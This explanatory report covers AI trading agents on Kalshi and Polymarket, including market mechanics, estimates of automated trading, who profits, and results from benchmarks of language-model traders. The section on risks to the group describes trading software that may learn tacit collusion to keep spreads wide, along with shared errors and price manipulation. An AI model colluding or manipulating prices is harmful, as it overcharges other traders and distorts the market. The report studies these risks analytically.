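# AI trading agents in prediction markets: collusion, shared errors, manipulation and oversight

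## How event markets work and what a trading agent is

An event market, also called a prediction market, is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a real-world event, such as an election, a football match or the price of bitcoin at noon. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. It trades between $0 and $1 and is worth more the likelier the outcome is, so traders read its price as a rough probability. The two main venues are Kalshi and Polymarket. On both, software now places many of the orders, and some of that software runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programs with different owners therefore trade in the same market with real money, and each one's results depend partly on what the others do.

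### One contract from listing to payout

A venue might list a contract on whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at the next meeting, along with the rules for deciding the answer. The contract has no price at first. On Polymarket, the first price appears when, for example, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. Because the offers add up to a dollar, the venue matches them and turns that dollar into one Yes token and one No token. Exactly one of the two tokens will pay $1, and the money to pay it has already been collected. The platform takes neither side of the trade.

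Suppose a trader believes the chance of a cut is 70% and buys 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents each, for $60. If the cut comes, the contracts pay $100 and the trader gains $40. If it does not, the trader loses the $60. Weighting each result by the trader's belief gives an expected profit of 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $60 = $10. More generally, someone who buys *n* contracts at price *p* and believes the probability is *q* expects to make *n*(*q* − *p*) dollars. The expected profit of $10 depends on the trader's estimate being right. If the true chance is 60%, the purchase breaks even on average, and if it is 50%, it loses an average of $10.

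Fees reduce the expected profit. In a 2022 filing with its regulator, Kalshi set its general trading fee at 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up to the next cent, where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price. A fee comparison by the news site InGame (2026), updated in September, still fits that formula. The fee on this purchase is $1.68, which cuts the expected profit to $8.32. To break even, the trader would need to put the probability at nearly 62%. Until it changed its fees on 20 November 2026, Polymarket used the same formula with a different rate for each subject. Its fee on the same 100 contracts was 96 cents in politics, $1.68 in crypto and nothing in geopolitics.

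The trader does not have to wait for the meeting. Suppose a speech by the bank's governor raises the price someone will pay for Yes to 75 cents. On Polymarket, the trader can sell. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trader on Kalshi can close a position by buying the opposite side, after which the exchange cancels the pair. Here, the trader would buy 100 No contracts at 25 cents each. Each Yes and No pair has cost 85 cents and is worth a dollar, so the profit is $15 before fees, or $12 after two rounds of Kalshi's fees, whether or not the bank cuts the rate. A trader, whether a person or a program, can therefore make money by guessing what other traders will soon believe.

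The payout on a contract held to the end depends on resolution, the official decision on which outcome occurred. Polymarket uses two methods. For most questions, anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, through a system called UMA. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands. An objector posts an equal bond, which starts a second round, and a second objection sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's token. A disputed resolution takes four to six days in all. For markets on whether an asset's price will go up or down, a data feed supplies an average price at the start of the period and another at the end, and a fixed rule compares the two to settle the contract. Payouts therefore always depend on the event indirectly, through a reading of a written rule, a vote or a number from a feed.

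### The order book, makers and takers

Both venues match traders through an order book, a public list of open offers to buy, called bids, and offers to sell, called asks. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest ask is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37 cents, but someone buying immediately pays 40 and someone selling immediately gets 34. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site displays the last traded price instead. A program that uses the displayed probability as an input can therefore be relying on a price at which nobody is currently willing to trade.

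Yes and No orders share one order book. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best bid for Yes is 71 cents and the best ask is 74. The offer to sell Yes at 74 cents is in effect a bid for No at 26, and the bid for Yes at 71 is in effect an offer to sell No at 29.

The trader who posts an order that waits is the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker. Makers supply liquidity, the ease with which others can trade in size at a fair price, and earn the spread in return. A maker who bids 71 cents for Yes and 26 cents for No, and finds a seller for each, has paid 97 cents for a certain dollar. But the maker risks having only one of the bids accepted, by a taker who knew something the maker didn't. Older theory surveyed in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) treats the spread as compensation for this risk. Venues also favour makers in their fees.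 Under its schedule up to November, Polymarket charged makers nothing and gave them part of the takers' fees. Kalshi once exempted makers too, but InGame reports that it now charges them in some markets, at a quarter of the general rate.

An order on Polymarket is a message stating the contract, side, price and size, which the trader signs with a private cryptographic key. The company's matching service checks the signature and the balance, then either pairs the order with a waiting one or adds it to the order book. In some crypto and finance markets, Polymarket first holds a taker's order for 250 milliseconds, a delay that matters to software but not to a person. Matched trades settle on Polygon, a public blockchain. The signature proves that the holder of the key authorised the trade, but it doesn't show whether that holder was a person or a program.

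### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is a US exchange under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives. The law firm Cahill (2026) explains that any platform offering event contracts to the American public must register with the CFTC, though the agency and several states are in court over who may regulate what. Polymarket has a US venue, which takes dollars and lists fewer contracts, and an international one, which takes cryptocurrency and is what most people mean by the name. ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) reports that the company went offshore in 2022 after settling federal charges that it ran an unregistered derivatives market, then returned at the end of 2025 by buying a licensed exchange. Kalshi had about two-thirds of the combined volume in mid-2026, mostly because of sports.

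The difference that matters for research is that Polymarket's international trades are recorded on a blockchain anyone can read. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million of these trades, made by 2.48 million wallets, or blockchain accounts, between November 2022 and March 2026. The data include each trade's time, price and quantity, both wallets, and which of the two was the maker, but not who controls each wallet. One person may run several wallets, several people may share one, and none of these fields shows whether a trader is a human or a bot.

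The same data suggest that prices can be read only as rough probabilities. If prices were exactly right, purchases at every price would break even on average. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that contracts bought below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents. Long shots therefore look overpriced, but the estimated loss is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero, and it becomes a gain of 4.1 cents when the calculation weights every event equally instead of every dollar.

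### Three kinds of trading agent

A trading agent is any software that places orders without a person approving each one. A program that drafts an order and waits for its owner to confirm it is not a trading agent. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and takes its profits and losses.

The oldest kind is the fixed-rule bot, which follows rules written in advance. For example, it might buy a Yes and a No together whenever the pair costs less than 97 cents. The same market data always produce the same order, and anyone who can read the code can predict what the bot will do next. Ordinary financial markets have relied on such software for decades. According to Aldridge, high-frequency firms had taken over most market making by the late 2000s.

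In an LLM agent, a large language model decides what to trade. For example, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gave each of six models $10,000 of real money in early 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a program sent the model current prices, the rules for settling each contract, its holdings and its recent results. The model could search the web and keep notes before issuing its orders. The program blocked any trade that would put more than 15% of the account into one market. People monitored the system as a whole but did not approve individual trades. An observer can't tell from such an agent's instructions what its next order will be, because the model might act on a news story that its operator has never seen.

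A learning trader gets its behaviour from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. For a trader, the reward is usually profit. The developers choose the reward and the practice market, and training produces the strategy. A language model could also become a learning trader if someone trained it further on trading profits. Showing a model its past results does not train it in this sense. Zhang and colleagues' agents received a summary of their recent wins and losses in each cycle, which may well have changed their decisions but did not alter the underlying models.

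A harder case to classify is a language model that writes a set of trading rules, which then run as ordinary code. If the operator leaves the code alone, the system is a fixed-rule bot, and a surprising headline cannot alter an order unless the rules already provide for it. But if the model rewrites the code every half hour in light of new results, it has as much control as a model that issues the orders itself. The classification should therefore depend on what can change the next order, and how soon. It still matters who wrote the rules, because a thousand operators who ask the same model for a bitcoin strategy may get similar ones, and their bots could all fail on the same afternoon even if no language model is trading.

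### Risks that belong to the group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful vocabulary for what can go wrong between agents. It defines multi-agent risks as those that emerge, become much more challenging or change in kind when several AI systems interact, and excludes those that would arise in much the same way with a single system. It distinguishes three failure modes by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation between them is wanted.

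Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In an event market, this mostly happens when one operator runs several agents. If one agent buys Yes at 60 cents while another buys No at 42 cents, the operator has paid $1.02 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

Conflict, in their broad sense, occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach one outcome although another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. A single trade held to resolution does not qualify, since before fees one side's gain is the other's loss. The waste comes from activity around the trade. Aldridge describes the race for speed on stock exchanges in these terms. Each firm pays for faster systems so that rivals cannot trade on its outdated offers before it updates them. Once every firm has done this, they have all spent money and none has an advantage.

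Collusion is cooperation in settings where the public wants competition. For example, four market makers might all bid 55 cents and ask 65 when each could profitably bid 59 and ask 61. Every taker then buys or sells at a price 4 cents worse. In tacit collusion, the makers keep to such prices without communicating, because each expects to be punished for undercutting the others. Hammond and colleagues warn that software may learn to collude because it is profitable, even if no developer intends it.

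Testing agents one at a time will not find these failures, because agents that each pass their own test can still fail together. Hammond and colleagues showed this in a simulated driving experiment. They trained one language model on the American convention for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull right) and another on the Indian one (pull left), then put both on the same road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training, even though each specialised model followed the rule it had learned. The researchers deliberately chose conventions that clash, so the result doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

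The same holds in a market. A market maker's wide spread may be ordinary caution, and whether it is collusion depends on what the other makers are doing and how they would respond to a better offer. Individual accuracy also doesn't determine how often forecasters are wrong together. Two forecasters who are each wrong on 30% of questions are both wrong on 9% if their errors are independent, and on 30% if they always err together. One can test an agent against simulated rivals, and Hammond and colleagues recommend work of this kind, but that is already a test of a group, and its result may not hold for other rivals.

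Some worries about trading agents are not failure modes in this scheme. Suppose the interest-rate contract jumps from 60 to 75 cents within a minute. One program may have exploited information by reading the bank's announcement first and buying from makers who had not yet changed their offers. This takes only one agent and makes the price more accurate, at the makers' expense. Alternatively, a dozen agents built on the same model may have misread the announcement in the same way. The price is then wrong, though no one intended it, and onlookers may mistake the shared error for independent agreement. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the risk factors, the conditions that can lead to any of the three failure modes. A third possibility is manipulation, in which someone bought to move the price, hoping other programs would follow. A single trader can attempt manipulation,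 and may instead target the measurement that settles the contract. Collusion between makers would more likely appear as a spread that never narrows than as a jump. In the first three cases, the public record could show the same run of purchases from several wallets. Telling them apart requires knowing who owned the wallets, what their software had read and what each would have done without the others.

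## How much of the trading is automated and who profits

Polymarket does not ask users to declare a bot when they register, according to *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* by the wallet-tracking company 0xinsider. Polymarket's trading records don't label bots either, so researchers have to infer automation from how a wallet behaves. Their estimates of automated wallets' share of the money traded range from a quarter to three-quarters, depending on the test they use. The broadest analyses agree that most of these wallets lose money and a few make a great deal.

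### How researchers identify a bot

Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), an analysis by a company that indexes blockchain records, labels a wallet as automated if, within the same month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and its median gap between orders was under a minute. Few people could keep that up, although a team sharing one account in shifts might. The test misclassifies many more bots as people than people as bots. For example, it counts a bot as an ordinary trader if the bot trades only during basketball games or acts every ten minutes. It also leaves out orders that are never matched, because they don't reach the blockchain.

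The result also depends on which fills the researcher times. A large order waiting in the book can fill in many small pieces while its owner is asleep, so Bitquery timed each order by its first fill. When it timed every fill instead, its count of machine-run wallets rose from 12,685 to 17,329, and their share of the money rose from 28.3% to 44.1%.

A simpler test counts trades. Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, labels a wallet a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active or makes 1,000 trades in all. The Bloomberg article *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, April 2026) applied this rule to every Polymarket wallet active since the start of 2025. Over those 16 months, a person who made three trades a day would pass 1,000 and be labeled a bot. One order can also count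 as several trades. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a $100 purchase filled by two sellers, which is recorded as two trades. The rule can also miss bots, because a slow program that started recently may fall short of both thresholds.

Other tests combine several signs of automation. Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, an analysis for the data firm Dune, defines a heavy bot as an address with at least 10,000 trades in a month, spread over at least 20 days and 20 hours of the day. A second category, active bots, requires 1,000 trades over ten days. Armani classified only takers, so the test could miss a program that mostly posts offers and waits. It can also mistake people for bots. Some Telegram tools show the prompt "BTC up or down?" and place the order with a single tap, and Armani found the resulting stream of small trades indistinguishable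 from automation. Jeff (2026), in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*, an article from the investment firm IOSG, adds that copy-trading services route ordinary customers' money through bots, which raises the measured bot share.

The number of markets a wallet trades in is a weaker sign that it is a bot. The bots in 0xinsider's sample traded in 6,487 markets on average, against 384 for the humans, but some of that gap arises because the company uses the number of markets to decide which wallets are bots. A person can also trade in more markets than a bot does. A new bitcoin market opens every five minutes, so a person can trade in a dozen of them in an hour, while a program that quotes prices for one long-running election contract trades in only one market.

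The lack of a website profile is a poor test of whether a Polymarket wallet is run by a bot, even though a program can trade without opening the site. Bitquery looked up all 2.3 million wallets in its study and found that 9.6% of the machine-run wallets had no profile, compared with 14.6% of all wallets. Of the machine-run wallets, 77.2% had a username that somebody had chosen. The busiest accounts by fees include "swisstony" and "mooseborzoi".

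### Shares of wallets, trades and dollars

Bitquery's record covers 1.65 billion trades from September 2025 to 19 August 2026. About 1 in 200 wallets met the test for being machine-run. These wallets made 63.1% of the trades but accounted for only 28.3% of the money traded, because their average trade was less than a quarter the size of everyone else's. These shares include every trade by any wallet that met the test in at least one month. Counting only trades from the months when a wallet met the test lowers the shares to 56.5% of trades and 23.9% of money.

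Machines' share of the money traded rose from about 16% in September 2025 to 30.8% in August 2026. Trades with a machine on at least one side made up 48.6% of the money that August. These two August figures imply that machines traded with each other in about 13% of the money and with other wallets in about 36%. Machines can also affect one another without trading, by reacting to each other's offers, so the 13% doesn't measure how much they interact.

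Automated trading makes up a larger share of volume when the outcome is due sooner. Machines supplied 55.3% of the money in trades made within 15 minutes of a market's close, and 16.2% in those made more than a week before. Using a different test, Armani found a similar pattern in Polymarket's crypto markets, where bots made 62% of the volume in 15-minute contracts and 31% in those lasting four hours or more.

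The table sets the main estimates side by side. A dash means that the analysis gives no figure.

| Analysis | Wallets it singles out | Share of wallets | Share of trades | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | Orders in all 24 hours of a day, median gap under a minute | 0.5% | 63.1% | 28.3% |
| Bitquery, timing every fill | The same test applied to fills | 0.7% | – | 44.1% |
| Silverman and colleagues | 50 trades per active day, or 1,000 in all | 5% | – | 75% |
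| Armani, 15-minute crypto markets | At least 1,000 trades over ten days in a month | – | – | 62% |

The 5% and 75% in the third row come from a summary of the Bloomberg analysis, PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*. Bloomberg's rule selects ten times as large a share of wallets as Bitquery's, which probably explains most of the difference in dollars. A group of wallets can account for a large share of the money without being automated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of 3.1 million Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money committed, and some of those wallets may belong to rich people. In 2024, one trader with several accounts reportedly bet more than $30 million that Donald Trump would be elected.

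Sources also measure dollar volume differently. Bitquery counts the money that changed hands, while Armani counts notional volume, the amount the contracts would pay if they won. By Armani's measure, 100 contracts bought at 5 cents each count as $100, although the buyer spent $5. Raw blockchain totals are higher still, because Polymarket's own routing addresses appear as takers. Removing those records cut Qin and Yang's total from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion. Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or a partner, also inflates volume, according to a Columbia study that Fortune (2025) covered.

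### Who makes money

Most Polymarket wallets lose money. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, covers 588 million trades on the platform worth $67 billion. Charles Martineau of the University of Toronto, a co-author, told Bloomberg that about 69% of traders since 2022 had lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets, roughly 0.3% of all wallets, took 76.5% of the profits. In an earlier draft with data to October 2025, which Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, summarised for InGame, 70.8% lost money and the top 1% of profitable wallets took 84.1% of the profits.

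Data from 2026 look much the same. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027, for a conference next year) estimated results for 1.54 million wallets up to 17 October and found that 68.7% had lost money. The top 1% took 89.2% of all profits, but that is 1% of all wallets, including those that lost money, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 76.5%. In all these studies, one person with ten wallets counts as ten traders, which could make profits look less concentrated than they are.

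It is harder to tell whether automation is profitable. Silverman and colleagues found that the wallets they labelled as bots together gained $131 million, and that everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the gain went to 823 wallets, fewer than 1% of those labelled, that each made more than $100,000. Most labelled wallets lost money. The labelling rule may also favour winners, because a wallet that loses its stake in the first week stops trading before it reaches 1,000 trades.

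Bitquery got a different result for markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026. The 3,362 wallets it identified as machine-run lost $0.5 million before fees and $2.8 million after. The other 84,417 wallets gained $0.8 million before fees and lost $3.9 million after. Of the machine-run wallets, 34.4% made a profit, compared with 37.8% of the rest. These figures exclude the rebates that Polymarket pays to makers, which Armani put at 20–25% of fees in early 2026. Even if the machine-run wallets had received a quarter of all the fees, they would still have lost about $1.1 million.

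The two results don't necessarily conflict. Nine days of trading in short markets is little evidence about markets on elections and championships, which run for months, and the Bloomberg rule covers many more wallets. Fees also matter, because Polymarket didn't charge takers until January 2026, and a strategy that made money in 2025 might not have stayed profitable after that. Bloomberg's gains and losses cancel out, which suggests that its totals exclude fees.

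The evidence in Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) is closer to Bitquery's. The study followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June. The median account made 46 trades, and the typical account lost less than $2. But 11% of accounts made 1,000 trades or more, trading on an average of 39 of the 42 days. Of these very active accounts, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained more than $1,000. Pew doesn't call them bots, though many probably are. It found its accounts by collecting the latest 4,000 trades on each of ten popular events. This method tends to pick up frequent traders, so the share of very active accounts on the whole platform is likely to be well below 11%.

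Some of the more striking claims about bot profits come from samples skewed toward winners. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets were bots. As Jeff points out, a list chosen by profit can't show how bots do as a group. 0xinsider found that 66.4% of the bots in its sample were profitable, against 45.3% of the humans, but both groups made money overall, a combined $243 million. Since one trader's gain is another's loss, the sample must leave out many losing traders.

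Whether a trader is a maker or a taker is a better guide to results than whether the trader is automated. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post offers and wait (making), while unsuccessful ones accept posted prices (taking). In the earlier draft, always making rather than always taking was associated with a probability of losing money that was nearly 36 percentage points lower. The median user had never posted an offer that someone accepted. Programs are well suited to making because it requires constant price updates, but people can also post offers and wait.

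In a paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Della Vedova found that the accounts he classed as retail traders picked the winning outcome more often than the bots did, yet lost tens of millions of dollars because they bought late and at poor prices. For example, a trader who buys at 90 cents and is right 88% of the time would lose an average of 2 cents per contract, while one who buys at 40 cents and is right 45% of the time would gain an average of 5 cents.

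A record of profits does not prove skill either. If a trader bets that one football team will win its group, reach the final and win the cup, and it does, all three winning bets reflect a single opinion. Jia and Sun simulated traders whose bets were linked in this way. When they tested for skill as if every bet were independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the wallets identified as skilled were false discoveries. A test that accounted for the links reduced that share to below 1%.

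### The informed minority

A market can be accurate even if most of its traders lose. Roberto Gómez-Cram and Yun Guo of London Business School, with Theis Ingerslev Jensen of Yale and others, studied which Polymarket accounts move prices towards the eventual outcome, a process called price discovery. According to TradeBytes (2026), they found that about 3% of traders account for most of it. This suggests that the price depends on a small part of the crowd, and that the rest mainly supply the money that rewards accurate traders. The usual case for prediction markets, by contrast, is that they pool the knowledge of a crowd.

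This seems to conflict with Della Vedova's conclusion that execution matters more than information. Both could be true if some accounts profit from better information and others from collecting the spread. The categories also overlap, because a program that reads an announcement a second before anyone else is both better informed and quicker. The informed minority probably includes people or less active programs as well as round-the-clock machines, since three per cent of the wallets in Bitquery's study would be about 70,000, more than five times the number that passed its test.

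Trading in Kalshi's 2024 election markets was just as concentrated. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used anonymized trading records from Kalshi. Users with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of all users and made 78.7% of the dollar volume. After fees, they earned 1.5 cents per dollar traded. Those who traded once lost 55.9 cents per dollar, and those with 2 to 100 trades lost nearly 10. Among users with more than 100 trades, the side they took was unrelated to how their home area voted. Crane and Strumpf take this as evidence that the traders who set the price acted on forecasts rather than loyalties.

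Reaching 5,000 trades in the 33 days of that study takes more than 150 a day. Crane and Strumpf write that such a user must be watching the market continuously or trading by algorithm, but they don't try to say which. Outsiders can't easily check, because Kalshi does not release the kind of account-level histories that Pew collected from Polymarket, which would show whether an account traded through the night. Kalshi's public data did let Whelan, Bürgi and Deng compare the returns of makers and takers across 300,000 contracts in *Makers and Takers*. Kalshi itself has more information about its customers than the blockchain shows about Polymarket's, including the ages and home zip codes in the records it gave Crane and Strumpf.

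### The claim that AI agents make 30% of the volume

Articles about prediction markets often state that AI agents account for 30% or more of trading. The claim dates from at least 25 January 2026, when Noda (2026), in *The Great Prediction War*, wrote that AI agents were executing "over 30% of all trades". Further down, the post gives the figure as a share of volume, which is a different quantity, and it cites no source for either. Noda was writing for BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure to developers. In February, Noda (2026), in *Prediction Markets Hit $5.9B*, repeated the number and used "AI agents" and "autonomous trading algorithms" interchangeably.

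By March the figure was being reported as a share of wallets. CoinDesk's *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* reports that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents and attributes the figure to the analytics platform LayerHub. Most of the article is an interview with the chief executive of Valory, which offers such an agent. Polyzone's *LayerHub* describes the platform as a tool for analysing wallets' activity and trade volume from blockchain data.

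If the claim is about wallets, it looks far too high. Thirty per cent of the wallets in Bitquery's study would be about 700,000, or 55 times the number Bitquery found trading around the clock. Bitquery's test misses slow programs, so it can't rule the claim out, but no published evidence supports the claim. If the claim is about dollars, 30% is close to Bitquery's figure for August 2026, but that figure covers all automation, including fixed-rule bots that involve no language model.

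A wallet's history doesn't record whether a language model or a simple script chose its trades, because both produce the same kind of signed order. A wallet that usually waits less than a second between orders is probably not using a large model to decide on each one, though a language model may have written its code or may adjust its settings every hour. At slower speeds, timing doesn't help distinguish them. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark acted every 15 to 45 minutes, and Bitquery's one-minute test would count one that placed a single order each time as an ordinary trader. The tests that find bots most reliably are therefore likely to miss many of the agents in which a language model makes the decisions.

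An outsider can be fairly confident about what software is making a trade only when its operator discloses it. Valory disclosed that Polystrat, the agent it launched on Polymarket in February 2026, uses language models. Polystrat made about 4,200 trades in roughly its first month, while Polymarket averaged more than 4 million trades a day over the period Bitquery studied. It is unknown how many of the other trades came from undisclosed language-model agents.

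## How language-model agents perform when they trade real money

In July 2026, two research teams reported profits from small trials of agents that used language models to trade event contracts with real money. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its program, Raven-Agent, had made $53.92 on Polymarket over 20 predictions, with $251 in positions still open. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on Kalshi for a month and called its return very encouraging. One of that team's five members works for Kalshi. In Raven-Agent, the model supplies probabilities, and fixed rules determine which trades to make and their size. Prediction Arena, an earlier and much bigger test, left those decisions to its six models, and all of them lost money.

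*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies on systems belonging to the researchers' own company. In February and March 2026, customers put real money into 3,505 accounts, all traded by the same Qwen model. After three weeks, 16.2% of the accounts were in profit and the median account had lost about half its value. The rules were harsh, with a 2.3% fee on every trade and periodic elimination of the weakest token. In the second group, about 100 agents at a time traded leveraged crypto contracts from June to mid-August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In the last week, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of ordinary accounts sampled from the same exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

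Newer models can do better on some financial tasks. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built predictive models from disguised data and chose how much to stake on them. The average return was 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 agents, 11.1% for Kimi K3 agents and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything. This test didn't involve event markets. Prediction Arena still provides the most detailed record for those markets, although newer models have replaced all six that it tested.

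### Prediction Arena on Kalshi

Zhang and colleagues ran their test for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each of the six models could trade its $10,000 on Kalshi in 29 series of contracts that the researchers had picked, covering weather, finance, crypto, politics, sport, entertainment and AI. All the models had the same instructions and tools.

At the start of each decision cycle, the program downloaded prices, credited any contracts that had settled, and sent the model its update. The instructions suggested that the model decide whether to bet on an outcome or a price movement, search the web, estimate a probability, check which side would win under the contract's rules, and calculate the expected profit after fees.

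Suppose a contract on New York's high temperature was priced at 60 cents and the model put the chance at 90%. It might order 2,400 contracts for $1,440. The program would check that the order was under the 15% limit and the account could cover the $40.32 fee. It would then send the order to Kalshi, where it would fail if nobody was selling at that price. After a purchase, the program valued the contracts at the highest bid. If that was 57 cents, the account would be worth $9,887.68, a loss of about $112 before any news about the weather.

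The agents could not post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, so they were always takers. Akey and colleagues found that taking is associated with losses. The table gives the agents' results. The win rate is the share of positions held to settlement that made money.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Return to 14 February | Return to 9 March | Win rate | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
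| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 30.9% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 51.9% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 48.0% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −30.5% | 28.8% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0 | 0.00% |

The Kalshi test mostly measured weather forecasting, because weather contracts are frequent and settle quickly. They made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model's results depended mainly on the accuracy of its first purchase in a market, and they found no link between results and the amount of research a model did. But GLM-4.7, the model that lost least, won fewer than a third of its settled positions. This is possible because a win rate doesn't account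 for the price paid for each position.

Grok 4.20's measured returns depended heavily on the dates chosen. It gained 10.9% in a 23-day run before the main test. In the main test, it was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later, it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets settled against it together, and it finished the test down 20%.

People often lose money on event contracts too. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the US midterm elections in November 2026, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Prediction Arena had no human or random trader choosing from the same list of contracts, so the models' losses don't show that they traded worse than people would have.

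### The same models on Polymarket

From 9 February to 9 March, the same six models also traded on Polymarket with real money and lost an average of 1.1%. The contrast with Kalshi is too weak to show that platform design matters a great deal, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. The agents bet on different events on Polymarket, because they searched the whole site for markets instead of working from a fixed list. They made only 481 trades in total, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return because it didn't trade. An agent that stakes 5% of its account can't lose more than 5%, so a small loss may only reflect small bets. Grok 4.20's win rate of 71.4%, which Zhang and colleagues highlight as the highest in the study, came from 18 trades and must mean either 5 wins in 7 positions or 10 in 14.

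The gap is probably smaller than the paper states. The paper gives an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but by its other figures the average account fell from $8,620 on 14 February to $7,605 on 9 March, a loss of about 12%. For the loss since 9 February to reach 22.6%, the average account would have had to fall another 12%, from about $9,830 to $8,620, in the five days before 14 February. Grok 4.20 did lose 9% in one session that week, but Claude never lost more than 2.64% in a day during the whole test. The 22.6% is close to the 24.0% average loss for the full 57 days and may be a mislabelled full-period figure. The loss for the overlapping weeks was more likely somewhat above 12%.

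Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models for three days in March with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11% and GLM-5 lost 4.09%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades there but gained 6.02% on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. Simulated orders always filled, even when no real trader would have taken the other side. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three days of simulated trading can't show whether the newer models are better.

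### Why good forecasts can lose money

A trader has to beat the market price, which is much harder than beating chance, and even good forecasters often fail to do it. Crane and Strumpf calculated the returns from trading on each of several poll-based election models at Kalshi's prices in the 2024 presidential contests. Trading on any of them would have lost money, even before fees.

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A market price can be scored the same way, and the forecaster's edge is the market's score minus the forecaster's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to reliably detect an edge of 0.02, and roughly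 four times as many for an edge of 0.01. Prediction Arena's models averaged 117 settled positions each, many of them on related weather questions, so the test was too small to reliably detect even an edge of 0.02.

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still place losing bets. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an event has three possible outcomes, A, B and C, priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents. A forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecast is poor but better than the prices, since its squared errors against the true chances add up to 1.12 and the market's add up to 1.33. A trader who bets only where the forecast and the price differ most buys A at 10 cents, although it is worth 5, and can expect to lose half the stake. The forecast was closer than the price only on B, where this trader did not bet.

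Gu and colleagues' solution is to bet on every outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Here, that could mean buying 51 contracts on A and selling 50 on B and 1 on C. The expected loss is $2.55 on A and 84 cents on C, but the expected gain on B is $39.50, for a total of about $36 before costs. With *p* for the forecast, *q* for the prices and *p\** for the true chances, a bet of 2(*p* − *q*) on each outcome has an expected profit of

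‖*p\** − *q*‖² − ‖*p\** − *p*‖² + ‖*p* − *q*‖²,

minus whatever the trader loses by pushing the price while buying. The first two terms together are the forecaster's edge over the market. The third can't be negative, so any forecast with an edge makes money if the market is deep enough.

A profit doesn't prove that an agent forecasts better than the market. If a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the agent forecasts 90%, the forecast is further from the truth than the price is. But buying still earns an expected 10 cents per contract, because the agent was right that the price was too low.

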